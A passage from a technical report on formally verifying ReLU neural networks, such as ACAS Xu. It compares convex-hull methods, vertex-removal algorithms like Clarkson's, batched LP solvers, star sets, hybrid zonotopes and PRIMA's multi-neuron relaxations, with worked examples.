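Each neuron whose input changes sign over the polytope entering a layer can add one dimension to the hull of the layer's output. This is because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, and the pre-activation z is an affine function of the layer's input, so only the |z| term can add a dimension. If the entering polytope has five dimensions and the inputs of m neurons change sign over it, the output hull has at most 5 + m dimensions, and never more than the number of neurons in the layer.

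A network with a single input shows what this does to the number of edges. Let x run from 0 to 1, and let the fifty hidden values be

ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 0.02), ReLU(x − 0.04), …, ReLU(x − 0.98).

As x increases, one neuron after another becomes active, and the output follows a path of fifty segments, each in a new direction. The 51 endpoints of these segments span fifty dimensions, so their hull is a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron. An edge joins every pair of vertices in a simplex, which gives this hull 1,275 edges.

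Suppose that a neuron in the next layer is positive at 25 of these vertices and negative at the other 26. Its boundary crosses 25 × 26 = 650 edges of the hull, and each crossing adds a point to the list. The same boundary can cross the true path at most 50 times, once per segment. Fifty such neurons would add 32,500 points to the hull's list and at most 2,500 to the path's. Most of the hull's new points lie on edges that aren't part of the true path.

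The ACAS Xu counts are also evidence that the hull had many edges. APNM's list grew by 312,963 points at the second layer, and an edge can cross each of the fifty boundaries at most once. At least 6,260 of the 52,003 pairs of points must therefore have been joined by edges. This gives each point an average of at least about 39 neighbours, compared with five for a corner of the five-dimensional input box. It does not prove that the hull had more than five dimensions, because some four-dimensional polytopes have an edge between every pair of vertices.

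Results on random polytopes suggest that such hulls are typical in high dimension. Kaibel and Remshagen study random points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 in *On the Graph-Density of Random 0/1-Polytopes*. As the dimension n grows, the expected share of pairs of points joined by an edge tends to one if the number of points stays below (√2 − ε)ⁿ for some positive ε, and to zero if it stays above (√2 + ε)ⁿ. For n = 50, (√2)ⁿ is about 33.6 million, far more than APNM's 313,286 points.

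Babecki, Elling and Ferber (2025), in *Sharp Threshold for Cliques in Random 0/1 Polytope Graphs*, give a shorter proof and find the number of points up to which every pair is an edge. This threshold is roughly 2^(0.17n), or about 370 points for n = 50. These theorems apply as n goes to infinity, and APNM's points are neither random nor limited to 0/1 coordinates, so the figures are only a rough guide. But if APNM's hulls are similar, its edge search spends most of its time confirming that pairs are edges.

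### The effect of a wider layer

In the first layer, the polytope has no more dimensions than the input box, and this limits the number of split vertices. A split vertex inside a k-dimensional face of the box normally has k neurons at zero, and each choice of k neurons gives at most one such point per face. A five-dimensional box has 32 vertices, 80 edges, and 80, 40, 10 and 1 faces of dimensions two to five. For fifty neurons, the maximum number of split vertices is therefore

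32 + 80·C(50, 1) + 80·C(50, 2) + 40·C(50, 3) + 10·C(50, 4) + C(50, 5) = 5,307,792.

For a hundred neurons the maximum is about 121 million points, 23 times as many as for fifty. The maximum grows roughly with the fifth power of the width because there are five inputs. Trained networks can stay far below this maximum. The algorithm as printed, which looks for crossings only on edges, could have found up to 4,032 points in the first layer of the ACAS Xu network, but APNM's count at the next layer was only 323.

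From the second layer on, a method that uses one hull per layer loses this protection, because the hull may have as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. The number of split vertices can then grow exponentially with the width. For example, the cube [−1, 1]ⁿ has 3ⁿ split vertices, or about 7 × 10²³ for fifty neurons.

### How many points the removal step deletes

ReLU maps the cube's 3ⁿ split vertices to 2ⁿ distinct points, because it sends both −1 and 0 to 0. For ten neurons, 59,049 points become 1,024. The surplus points are all duplicates, so removing them requires no linear programming. The remaining points are the corners of the cube [0, 1]ⁿ, so linear programming would not remove any more.

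Random points behave similarly in high dimension. Sidorov (2018), in *On the 1-convexity of random points in the d-dimensional spherical layer*, proves a bound that, for N points chosen uniformly in an n-dimensional ball, implies that all of them are vertices of their hull with probability at least

1 − N(N − 1)/2ⁿ.

The proof adapts an approach that Bárány and Füredi used in 1988. It relies on the fact that the hull of a moderate number of points fills very little of a high-dimensional ball. Let the ball have radius 1 and its centre at the origin, and let p be a point in the hull of v₁, …, vₖ. Then p·p is a weighted average of the products p·vᵢ, so at least one vᵢ satisfies p·vᵢ ≥ p·p. It follows that

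|p − vᵢ/2|² = p·p − p·vᵢ + |vᵢ|²/4 ≤ |vᵢ|²/4.

So p lies in a ball of radius at most ½ centred at vᵢ/2. The hull therefore fits inside k such balls, each with at most 1/2ⁿ of the volume of the large ball. A random point thus lies in the hull of the N − 1 others with probability at most (N − 1)/2ⁿ. Summing over all N points gives the bound.

In fifty dimensions, the probability that at least one of 323 random points is not a vertex is less than one in ten billion. For 313,286 points, it is still below one in ten thousand. In five dimensions, the bound on this probability for N points, N(N − 1)/2⁵, exceeds 1 when N is greater than six, so it is uninformative.

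Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) describe the same effect in machine-learning data. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, they argue that in datasets with more than a hundred dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the existing ones.

The points on APNM's list are not random, however. Before ReLU, a crossing lies between the endpoints of an edge, so it is not a vertex. ReLU can make it one by bending the edge there. Under one condition, ReLU does this to every point that the cut creates.

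**Proposition.** Suppose some of the layer's neurons are positive on all of the pre-activation polytope P, and their values alone determine each point of P. Then ReLU maps different split vertices to different points, and each of these points is a vertex of the new hull.

To prove this, take a split vertex s, and let F be the smallest face of P that contains it. There is an affine function a that is zero on F and negative on the rest of P. (If F is P itself, let a be zero everywhere.) Now define

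g = a − (the sum of |zₖ| over all neurons k with zₖ = 0 at s),

where zₖ is the k-th pre-activation. At s, g is zero. At every other point of P it is negative. Outside F this is because a is negative there. Within F, at least one of the zₖ in the sum is nonzero at any point other than s, by the earlier criterion for split vertices.

It remains to show that g is an affine function of the layer's output. The values of the always-positive neurons determine each point of P, so every affine function on P, including a and each zₖ, is an affine function of those values. Since |zₖ| = 2·ReLU(zₖ) − zₖ, the sum is also an affine function of the output. On ReLU(P), g, as a function of the output, reaches its maximum only at ReLU(s), so ReLU(s) is a vertex of the hull and is not the image of any point of P other than s.

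For the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, five always-positive neurons with linearly independent weights are enough to meet the condition, because the input box has five dimensions. If the list then consists of split vertices without duplicates, the removal step deletes nothing. The condition is harder to meet in later layers, where a forty-dimensional hull needs at least forty such neurons.

The parallelogram in the plane does not meet the condition because both of its neurons change sign. Only four of its six distinct mapped points are vertices. Non-vertex points are easy to find in small examples like this one, but they may be rare in a layer with fifty neurons. If they are rare, deleting them barely shortens the list.

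## Making the removal of non-vertices cheaper

The plain removal step solves a linear program for every point on the list, with one variable for each other point, even if almost none of them can be removed. Much of this work is avoidable, because a few dot products are enough to tell whether some points are vertices, and most of the others need to be compared with only part of the list.

### Finding vertices without linear programs

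After deleting duplicates by sorting, a verifier can try a few directions c and mark the point v with the largest product c·v as a vertex if no other point ties with it. The simplest directions are the coordinate axes, which pick out the point with the largest value of each coordinate. The smallest values are less useful after ReLU, because they are usually 0 and shared by many points. The origin, if it is on the list, is always a vertex, because every other point has a positive coordinate sum.

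In the parallelogram example, these checks find three of the four vertices: (1.5964, 0.1023), (0, 1.4526) and the origin. The fourth, (1.5420, 0), has the largest product for about 17% of directions, so testing a few random directions will probably find it.

Testing one direction takes N·n multiplications for N points with n coordinates. For 323 points and fifty neurons, that is 16,150 multiplications, about a ninth of the steps in the earlier bound for one linear program. If all 323 points are vertices and each is equally likely to have the largest dot product with a random direction, about 224 directions find half of them and 1,000 find 95%. In practice, some vertices barely stick out from the hull and will almost never have the largest product.

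Projecting the list of points onto a random plane covers all the directions in that plane at once. A standard planar algorithm finds the corners of the projection's convex hull, and each corner is the image of a vertex if no other point projects to the same place. For 323 random points in fifty dimensions, one projection typically identifies about ten vertices.

These checks never delete anything, so ordinary floating-point arithmetic is safe here.

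### Using the zeros that ReLU creates

The next filter is original, but it uses a standard fact about faces. After ReLU, no listed point has a negative coordinate. Suppose the tested point p has a zero in coordinate k and is a convex combination of other listed points. The weighted average of their k-th coordinates is then zero, and since none of these coordinates is negative, every point with positive weight must also have a zero in coordinate k. So p can only be a convex combination of points that are zero wherever p is zero.

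The linear program for p needs only those points. It also needs only the equations for p's positive coordinates and for the sum of the weights, because the remaining equations reduce to 0 = 0. Here is the filter on seven points from a layer with three neurons:

| Tested point | Positive coordinates | Points to compare with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | none | none | stays |
| (4, 0, 0) | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | stays |
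| (0, 4, 0) | 2 | (0, 0, 0) | stays |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1, 2 | (0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) | goes: weights ½, ¼, ¼ |
| (2, 0, 2) | 1, 3 | (0, 0, 0), (4, 0, 0) | stays |
| (0, 2, 2) | 2, 3 | (0, 0, 0), (0, 4, 0) | stays |
| (1, 1, 2) | 1, 2, 3 | all six others | goes: midpoint of (2, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 2) |

The filter reduces the total number of weights in the seven programs from 42, or six each, to 15. Several of the programs need no solver. For example, for (2, 0, 2), both remaining points have a third coordinate of 0, so no average of them can reach 2. If a point has only one positive coordinate, sorting the points on that axis is enough, because only the two ends can be vertices.

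To find the points for each linear program, a verifier can store each point's pattern of zeros as a string of bits. The pattern for fifty neurons fits into one 64-bit word, so comparing two patterns takes one or two processor instructions.

The saving depends on how much the patterns vary. If each coordinate of each point were independently zero with probability ½, a given point would qualify for another's program with probability (¾)⁵⁰, or about 6 in 10 million. Among 323 points there would probably be no such pair, in which case every point would be a vertex and no linear program would be needed. Real patterns are much more alike, because neighbouring points of a polytope differ in only a few signs. Neurons that are positive at every point do not help the filter.

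Errors in the zeros do not affect soundness either. If rounding turns a zero into a tiny positive number, a linear program may leave out a point that it should include. This makes weights harder to find, so the only possible mistake is that the verifier keeps a point it could have deleted.

### Clarkson's algorithm

The remaining linear programs can still contain many non-vertices. Clarkson's 1994 algorithm, which Avis and Jordan describe and test, avoids this by comparing each point only with vertices it has already found. Let E be the set of known vertices, for instance those from the filters.

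1. Pick a point p that is neither in E nor deleted.
2. Solve a linear program to test whether p lies in the hull of E.
3. If it does, delete p.
4. If it does not, the solver provides a direction c with c·p > c·q for every q in E. Find the listed point p′ with the largest product c·p′ and add it to E.
5. Repeat until every point is in E or deleted.

The new point p′ is a vertex because it has the largest dot product with c. It cannot already be in E, because c·p′ is at least c·p, which is larger than the dot product of c with any point of E. If p′ differs from p, p stays on the list for another test.

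Each linear program classifies one point, either by deleting p or by adding p′ to E, so N programs are enough. If the hull has K vertices, no program has more than K weights, compared with N − 1 in the classical method. The method also scans the whole list for each new vertex, which takes about K·N·n multiplications in total. Fukuda and colleagues call it the fastest practical method for the equivalent problem with inequalities. They also give a version that uses only the signs in simplex tables, but its running-time bound grows exponentially with the dimension.

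In the parallelogram example, suppose E starts with the three vertices from the coordinate checks and the origin. The point (0.6110, 0) lies just outside their triangle, and the direction (1, −20) separates it from all three. Scanning the list in that direction finds the missing vertex, (1.5420, 0). A second test of (0.6110, 0) deletes it, and a test of (0, 0.9364) deletes that point too. The step takes three linear programs with three or four weights each, instead of six with five each.

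The loop must return to p after adding p′, or it can lose a vertex. Eppstein's short description leaves out some details and, read literally, moves on to the next point instead. For example, with the points 0 and 2 on a line and E empty, the test of 0 may return the direction +1, which adds 2 to E. The loop then moves on to 2, which is already in E, and stops without adding the vertex 0.

Clarkson's order of work also avoids two faults of the classical test. A second copy of a vertex in E lies in the hull of E, so the verifier deletes the copy and keeps the original. Solver errors do not add up as they can in the classical method, because E never loses a point. A point that was within distance τ of the hull of E when it was deleted is therefore still within τ of the final hull.

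### Ties

Avis and Jordan point out that Clarkson's description assumes only one point has the largest product. If several points tie, the algorithm may pick one that is not a vertex. Ties are common after ReLU. In the direction (0, −1), for example, the points (0, 0), (0.6110, 0) and (1.5420, 0) all have product 0, and the middle one is not a vertex.

A wrong choice leaves a surplus point in E but does not change the hull, so it does not affect soundness. However, if the next layer uses the midpoint test for edges, surplus points can make the test give a wrong result.

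Avis and Jordan suggest a further search among the tied points, which somewhat increases the worst-case running time. Eppstein's simpler rule chooses the tied point with the largest first coordinate, breaks any remaining ties by the second coordinate, and so on, with negligible extra work. The tied points all lie on one face of the hull, and each comparison narrows it to a smaller face until one vertex remains. For inequalities, Fukuda and Szedlák (2016), in *Redundancies in Linear Systems with two Variables per Inequality*, avoid ties by shooting a ray from a slightly shifted interior point, so that it meets one boundary before all others.

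### How much Clarkson's algorithm saves

Avis and Jordan timed an implementation of Clarkson's algorithm from cddlib against the classical method in their own library, lrslib. Both use exact arithmetic. The four tests on lists of points gave these times in seconds:

| Points | Dimension | Vertices | Clarkson, one core | Classical, one core | Classical, 160 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,075 | 35 | 36 | 194 | 9,518 | 203 |
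| 20,001 | 3 | 20,000 | 1,899 | 4,833 | 51 |
| 2,001 | 63 | 2,000 | 16,270 | 27,042 | 668 |
| 500 | 100 | 500 | 6,747 | 15,067 | 203 |

On the first list, where more than 99% of the points are surplus, Clarkson's algorithm on one core was 49 times as fast as the classical method, and slightly faster than the classical method on 160 cores. On the other lists, where nearly every point is a vertex, it was only 1.7 to 2.5 times as fast. A factor of about two is expected there, because E grows from empty to the full list, so the average linear program is half the full size.

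The two programs come from different libraries, so some of the difference may be due to the software, and Avis and Jordan say they did not intend a comparison with other methods. High redundancy also does not guarantee a speedup. In one of their tests, only 949 of 20,029 inequalities were needed, but Clarkson's algorithm took 455 seconds and the classical method took 237.

The list from a fifty-neuron layer may resemble the 500 random points more than the 9,075, since lists of high-dimensional points tend to consist mostly of vertices. Clarkson's algorithm would then save about half the time, and extra processors would save far more. Each classical test on the 500 points took 30 seconds on average, even though their coordinates were between 1 and 9. Values in a hidden layer are fractions with many more digits, which would slow exact arithmetic further.

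Avis and Jordan know of no public parallel implementation of Clarkson's algorithm. A simple one would test a batch of points in parallel against the same set E of vertices found so far. Every deletion would remain valid whatever vertices the other processors add, because E only grows. Some work would be wasted when several tests lead to the same new vertex.

A verifier can also estimate what share of the points is redundant before it runs the full removal step. If it tests 100 points chosen at random and can delete none of them, then with 95% confidence fewer than 3% of the list is redundant. It can then skip the removal without affecting soundness, as long as the next cutting step tolerates redundant points. In the algorithms of Zago and colleagues, a faster removal step would save little time because the edge search takes much longer.

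### A version with quadratic programs

The method by Zhuang follows a similar pattern but uses quadratic programs, which minimise a squared distance. It starts with the points that have the largest and smallest value of each coordinate. For each remaining point x, it then builds a small reference set:

1. Start with one known vertex.
2. Find the point q in the hull of the reference set that is closest to x.
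3. If the distance is zero, x lies in that hull, and the search for x ends.
4. Otherwise, find the listed point with the largest product in the direction x − q, add it to the reference set, and return to step 2.

Finally, the method adds the reference set to the list of vertices. In Zhuang's example with nine points in the plane, the search for the point (40, 38) starts from (10, 26). The first direction adds (62, 69), the second adds (72, 20), and the triangle formed by these three points contains (40, 38).

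Zhuang proves that the distance shrinks in every round, but this doesn't guarantee that it reaches zero. It does reach zero, because each round adds a point that lies further in the direction x − q than any point in the reference set. That point must be new, and a finite list contains only finitely many new points. Zhuang's published proof also requires the point with the largest product to be unique, so the method needs a rule for ties.

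For a list of N points with K vertices, Zhuang's worst-case bound is of order NK⁵ + N²Kn with an interior-point solver, which becomes N⁶ if every point is a vertex. The second term arises because the list is scanned up to K times for each of the N points, whereas Clarkson's algorithm scans it at most K times in total. For the first list in the timings, Zhuang's bound gives about 650 billion steps, and Clarkson's algorithm, with the linear-programming bound used earlier, gives about 450 million. Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

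The paper compares its method only with algorithms that construct facets, and does not cite Clarkson's 1994 algorithm. It reports no running times, so it gives no evidence that quadratic programs are faster in practice. The word "exact" in its title also needs qualifying, because an interior-point solver returns a small positive distance even for a point inside the hull, and the user has to choose a tolerance below which a distance counts as zero.

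### Approximate hulls

If nearly every point is a vertex, removing only non-vertices cannot shorten the list much. A verifier could also delete vertices that barely extend beyond the hull of the other points, and compensate for the part of the hull that is lost.

*Robust Vertex Enumeration for Convex Hulls in High Dimensions* (Awasthi, Kalantari and Zhang, 2018) gives an algorithm that can do the first part. It follows Clarkson's pattern but replaces each linear program with an iterative test. To test p, the algorithm keeps a point q in the hull of E and looks for a point v of E that is at least as far from q as from p. If it finds one, it moves q to the point closest to p on the segment from q to v. If every point of E is closer to q than to p, the perpendicular bisector of the segment from q to p separates p from the hull, and the algorithm uses p − q as the direction c for the next scan.

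Let R be the largest distance between two listed points. For any chosen t between 0 and 1, the algorithm returns a set of vertices such that every point of the original hull lies within tR of the new one. If it returns K points, the number of steps is of order

NK(n + 1/t²).

Because of the 1/t² term, high accuracy requires many steps. For 323 points in fifty dimensions, all of which the method keeps, a tolerance of t = 0.01 gives about a billion steps, compared with about 48 million in the linear-programming bound. At t = 0.1 the number of steps falls to 16 million, but the hull may be wrong by a tenth of its diameter.

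If the verifier does not compensate for such an error, it can produce a false proof. In the parallelogram example, suppose the verifier may delete any point within 0.1 of the hull of the points it keeps. It may then delete (1.5420, 0), which lies 0.0986 outside the triangle of the other three vertices. The largest difference between the first and second coordinates in that triangle is 1.4941, so the verifier would report as proved that the difference never exceeds 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.5420.

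Enlarging the hull by the error bound restores soundness. If every deleted point lies within δ of the new hull, the original hull lies inside the new hull plus a ball of radius δ. The largest value of c·y on the enlarged set is its largest value on the remaining points plus δ|c|, where |c| is the Euclidean length of c. In the example, this gives 1.4941 + 0.1·√2 ≈ 1.6355, which is above the true maximum.

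The verifier can carry δ through the network as a single number without adding points to the list. An affine map with matrix W multiplies the radius by at most the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. ReLU does not increase the radius. Any new deletions in the layer add their own error.

This can give a much smaller allowance than the box of residuals from the exact test. Consider 50 × 50 matrices with entries chosen at random from 0.2 and −0.2. The absolute values in each row add up to 10, as in the earlier example where the box grew up to a millionfold over six layers. The spectral norm is only about 2.8, so the radius of the ball grows by a factor of about 500 over six layers. For other matrices the box is the better choice, and a verifier can compute both.

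The same scheme also handles rounding in the coordinates. Awasthi and colleagues show that the bound grows from tR to (t + ε)R if each computed point is within εR of the exact one.

However, a small tolerance probably won't delete many points in a wide layer. Among 323 random points on the unit sphere in fifty dimensions, the largest inner product between a given point p and the others is typically about 0.4, while p·p is 1. So p lies at least about 0.6 outside the hull of the others, and deleting it introduces an error of at least that size. The points in a network are not random, though, and the method is worth trying where many of them lie close together, for example where a boundary cuts several neighbouring edges.

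### Solving many programs at once

The linear programs in the classical removal step share one matrix, whose columns are the listed points, and differ only in the tested point and the weight fixed at zero. Two solvers from 2026 are designed for such batches.

Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026), in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, solve a batch of linear programs together on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many identical calculations at the same time. Their method approaches the solution by repeatedly multiplying by the constraint matrix and needs no factorisation. Solving the programs together turns many matrix-vector products into one matrix-matrix product. On one benchmark matrix, the time for these products stayed the same as the batch grew from 32 to 512 programs.

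When tightening the bounds on each variable in instances from neural-network verification, the solver was on average 25.7 times as fast as the commercial solver Gurobi, which solved the programs one at a time. Blin and colleagues interpret this as one GPU doing the work of 26 processor cores under ideal conditions. On most instances of a general benchmark collection, however, a conventional solver with 28 threads and a step limit was faster.

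The answers are approximate, so Blin and colleagues add a safety margin to every bound. For vertex removal, the verifier would have to check the returned weights or enlarge the hull by the residual, as described earlier.

Batching matters because a single removal program is often too small to use a GPU fully. With 323 points and fifty neurons, the program has at most 16,473 coefficients. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) excludes programs with fewer than 100,000 nonzero coefficients from its comparison, because factorisation takes relatively little computation at that size. *GPU Implementation of Second-Order Linear and Nonlinear Programming Solvers* (2025) reports practically no advantage on small instances and an average speed-up of more than tenfold on large ones at medium precision.

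The other batch solver reuses earlier solutions. Cumbo (2026) developed it in *manylp* for simulations of microbes, which require millions of linear programs with the same matrix. The solver stores each solution's basis, the set of variables that determines it, and uses one matrix product to find the other programs in the batch with the same basis. Only the rest go to a simplex solver. The largest simulation needed 76 simplex runs for 94.6 million programs. Each answer comes with a certificate, which proves infeasibility when no solution exists.

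In vertex removal, a basis normally consists of n + 1 listed points that form a simplex. The linear program for another point has the same basis if that point lies in the simplex, so one check could delete every point inside. In the parallelogram example, the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1.5420, 0) and (0, 1.4526) contains both removable points, so a single basis is enough to delete both.

This sharing fails for vertices, because a vertex lies in no simplex formed by other points, and a direction that proves one point is a vertex doesn't settle whether any other point is one. Little can therefore be reused when most points in the list are vertices. Cumbo's tests show a similar limit. On a set of linear programs with less in common, its CPU version solved 3,477 per second, while an older method of reusing bases solved 4,414.

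There are no published results on vertex removal for either solver, and their results with approximate methods differ. Cumbo tested several GPU solvers on the biological linear programs, including a batched one of the same general type as Blin and colleagues' solver. Most rarely reached the required accuracy. Cumbo attributes such failures to badly scaled matrices with many degenerate solutions. Lists of points after ReLU could have the same problem, because they contain many zeros and many points that nearly coincide.

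## Choosing between one hull, several pieces and methods without vertices

Solving the linear programs faster does not shorten the list of points, whose length is the main problem for a single hull in a wide layer. A verifier can instead keep the exact pieces separate, merge only some of them, or describe the set by linear constraints without listing its vertices.

### How PAPNM merges pieces

Like EPNM, PAPNM cuts each polytope into cells, with one list of vertices per cell. It then joins the lists in groups of d. In an example by Zago and colleagues, 13 lists with d = 3 become four groups of three and one group of one. With d = 1, PAPNM is the same as EPNM. If d is at least the number of cells, each layer ends with a single hull, as in APNM.

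The program joins two lists by appending one to the other. It must then apply ReLU before it deletes any points, as the printed algorithm does. Before ReLU, a crossing between two joined cells lies partway along an edge of the original polytope, so the feasibility test would remove it and the hull could miss outputs.

PAPNM merges only cells that come from the same polytope. Each polytope therefore produces at least one set, so the number of sets cannot fall from one layer to the next.

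Merging can also create more cells in later layers. For one ACAS Xu network, EPNM had 149 cells at the third layer, while PAPNM with d = 4 had 78 sets made from 11 polytopes. Only the last group from each polytope can be incomplete, so those 11 polytopes produced between 279 and 312 cells before merging. With d = 2, the number was between 213 and 234. This is probably because the merged polytopes are larger than the exact pieces, so they cross more orthant boundaries.

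### Why list order is arbitrary

The algorithm numbers the orthants by adding 2ⁱ⁻¹ for each neuron i that is positive, and PAPNM merges cells that are next to each other in this order. In the parallelogram example, the order is:

| Number | Signs before ReLU | Image after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −, − | the origin |
| 1 | +, − | segment from the origin to (1.542, 0) |
| 2 | −, + | segment from the origin to (0, 1.453) |
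| 3 | +, + | quadrilateral with area 0.826 |

With d = 2, PAPNM merges cell 0 with cell 1 and cell 2 with cell 3. The first merge adds nothing. The second joins the vertical spike to the quadrilateral, which gives the full APNM hull, with area 1.238. PAPNM therefore keeps two sets but has the same excess as a single hull.

Swapping the order of the two neurons, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes, but it exchanges cells 1 and 2. PAPNM then merges the origin with the spike, and the horizontal segment with the quadrilateral. Each merged set is already convex, so the result is exact.

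With more neurons, adjacent cells in the list can be very different. For example, orthants 3 and 4 of a three-neuron layer have the signs (+, +, −) and (−, −, +), which differ in every neuron. PAPNM doesn't pair these two if all eight cells exist, but it does if cell 0 is empty, because every later pair shifts by one.

### A better merging rule

Zago and colleagues present their rule as a simple example and say that other heuristics could improve it. One alternative, original to this report, merges cells whose signs differ only in a few chosen neurons.

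This limits the dimension of the merged set. If a polytope has p dimensions and the merged cells differ in the signs of m neurons, the hull of their images has at most p + m dimensions, for the same reason as in a whole layer.

It also limits the error. Suppose two cells differ only in neuron k, and the pre-activation of k ranges from l to u over both of them, with l < 0 < u. The union of the cells is convex, and every other neuron is linear on it. Any excess is therefore in coordinate k alone, where a convex combination can lie above the ReLU graph but not above the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The gap is largest at zero, so every point of the merged hull lies within

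h = −lu / (u − l)

of a true output. The verifier can merge across the neurons with the smallest h and keep the others separate.

In the parallelogram example, merging across the first neuron gives h = 0.87 for the lower two cells and 0.84 for the upper two. Merging across the second neuron gives 0.72 for the left two and 0.61 for the right two, so the rule chooses the second neuron. This merge is exact and has zero excess, but its h values are positive because h is only an upper bound on the excess.

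A more precise rule could estimate how much volume each merger adds. *Boosting Multi Neuron Convex Relaxation for Neural Network Verification* (2023) similarly uses estimated hull volumes to choose which neurons to relax together.

Some pieces need no merging because they lie inside another piece. In the parallelogram example, the horizontal segment and the origin both lie inside the quadrilateral, so the verifier can drop them without changing the set. It detects such a piece by using feasibility tests to check whether all the piece's points lie in the hull of another.

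### The triangle relaxation

Methods without vertices usually start from individual neurons. Let x be the input of a ReLU and y its output, and suppose x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. The convex hull of the neuron's graph is a triangle given by three inequalities:

y ≥ 0,

y ≥ x,

y ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l).

The third is the line used above, and the triangle's height at x = 0 is h. A stable neuron, one whose input never changes sign, needs only the equation y = x or y = 0.

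The verifier stores one system of linear constraints for the whole network. Each unstable neuron adds one variable and three inequalities, so the system grows linearly with the number of neurons. To find l and u, the verifier can minimise and maximise each neuron's input with two linear programs. It then checks the property with one more linear program for each output inequality.

Many verifiers avoid these linear programs by using looser bounds. As *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) explains, the DeepPoly method keeps the upper line but only one lower line, y ≥ αx, for some α between 0 and 1. With one linear bound on each side, the verifier can bound the network's output by substituting the bounds of one layer into the next.

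If the list of points is complete, one hull per layer is never looser than the triangle relaxation. The triangle inequalities define a convex set that contains every true pair of inputs and outputs, so it contains their hull. In the earlier two-layer example, whose true output is always 0, one hull per layer gives the range [0, 0.5], while the triangles give [−0.5, 0.5]. Neither range proves y ≤ 0.25, and only the hull's range proves y ≥ 0.

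### Star sets

A star set describes a polytope by a centre c, a matrix V and linear constraints on a vector of coefficients a:

{c + Va : Ca ≤ d}.

For a box, the coefficients can be the inputs themselves. An affine map changes only c and V.

An exact analysis splits the star in two when a neuron's input changes sign. One piece gets the constraint that this input is at least zero, and the other that it is at most zero, so each split adds one inequality to each piece but no coefficients. For ACAS Xu, every piece has five coefficients and starts with ten inequalities, however wide the layers are. The number of pieces can still double with each unstable neuron, as in EPNM.

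The relaxed version keeps one star and adds a coefficient and the three triangle inequalities for the neuron's output. For the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network, this gives at most 305 coefficients and 910 inequalities. The verifier needs at most 600 linear programs for the neuron bounds and one more for Property 1, whereas APNM's edge search needed about 49 billion at the third layer alone. But the relaxed star can be looser than APNM's hulls.

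Stars also keep the connection to the input. In an exact piece, the same coefficients a give both an input and its output, so if a linear program finds coefficients with an unsafe output, they give a real counterexample. In a relaxed star, the network may not be able to produce that output, so the verifier has to run the network on the input to check.

According to Zhang and Xu, earlier work used star sets to verify recurrent networks and later improved their scalability with a sparse version.

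### Hybrid zonotopes

A single hybrid zonotope can represent several exact pieces. As in a star, an affine map changes only the centre and the matrices that multiply the variables. Each unstable neuron adds the variables and equations described earlier, including one binary variable that determines which of the neuron's two linear pieces applies. With twenty binary variables, a hybrid zonotope can represent up to 2²⁰ pieces, or about a million, without listing them.

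Zhang and Xu find each neuron's input range with CROWN, which passes linear bounds through the network and needs no linear programs. The heavier computation comes at the end, when the verifier checks whether the set meets an unsafe region. This check is an ordinary linear program if every neuron is relaxed, but a mixed-integer linear program, which can take exponential time, if binary variables remain.

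The choice of which neurons to keep exact can determine whether a proof succeeds. In the two-layer example, h₁, h₂ and k₂ are unstable. Each has an input range of [−1, 1], so Zhang and Xu's area score is 0.5 for all three. Suppose the limit is two binary variables, so one neuron must be relaxed. If h₁ and h₂ stay exact and k₂ is relaxed, the upper bound on the output is 0, which proves y ≤ 0.25. If k₂ and either h₁ or h₂ stay exact, the upper bound is 1/3 and the proof fails. Because the area scores are equal, they don't help choose between these options. A verifier could instead try several choices or compute how much each one lowers the final bound.

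### Why group hulls are tighter than triangles

Hulls over small groups of neurons lie between a single hull for the whole layer and a separate triangle for each neuron. They capture some of the dependencies between neurons but use vertices only in low-dimensional spaces.

Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, illustrate this with two neurons whose inputs satisfy |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2 and x₂ ≤ 1.2. Separate triangles give the upper bounds

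y₁ ≤ 1 + 0.5x₁ and y₂ ≤ 0.75 + 0.375x₂.

At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, they allow y₁ + y₂ to be 2.75, although the true maximum is 2. The hull over both neurons includes another inequality:

y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2.

It follows from |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 2 because |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x. Since x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, the inequality gives the true maximum.

A group hull is tighter than the separate triangles only if the inputs in the group depend on each other. If they vary independently, the set of input-output pairs is a product of separate ReLU graphs. The hull of a product is the product of the hulls, so the group hull is the product of the triangles.

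Omitting stable neurons can have the same effect. The earlier network that computes a maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has only one unstable neuron. PRIMA leaves stable neurons out of its groups, so it applies only the triangle relaxation to this neuron, and the upper bound stays at 1.5. Mao and colleagues note that k-ReLU, the first multi-neuron method, sometimes reduces to the triangle relaxation, so they study a stronger relaxation whose constraints can involve all inputs of the layer. This stronger relaxation gives the true maximum in the example, as the whole-layer hull does.

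### How PRIMA limits the dimension

PRIMA computes hulls for overlapping groups of k neurons, with k = 3 in all its experiments. A layer of 100 neurons has 161,700 groups of three, so PRIMA divides the layer into smaller sets and uses only some of the groups within each. For each group, it proceeds as follows:

1. Bound the sums and differences of the group's inputs. Each input has coefficient −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, or 26 for three neurons.
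2. Cut the resulting polytope at zero, one input at a time.
3. Add one output variable at a time and take the hull of the two parts on either side of zero.
4. Add the inequalities of the final hull to the linear program for the whole network.

For three neurons, the first hulls have four dimensions instead of six, because they include only one output. Each further output adds one dimension.

PRIMA also approximates the hulls, using a dual description in which each stored point represents one inequality of the hull. It deletes a dual point if another meets all the same constraints with equality. This requires only comparing zeros and ones, without solving any linear programs.

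Deleting too many dual points is safe here because each deletion removes an inequality, which enlarges the hull, whereas APNM shrinks its hull when it deletes a true vertex. The approximation is exact in up to three dimensions and loses precision slowly above that.

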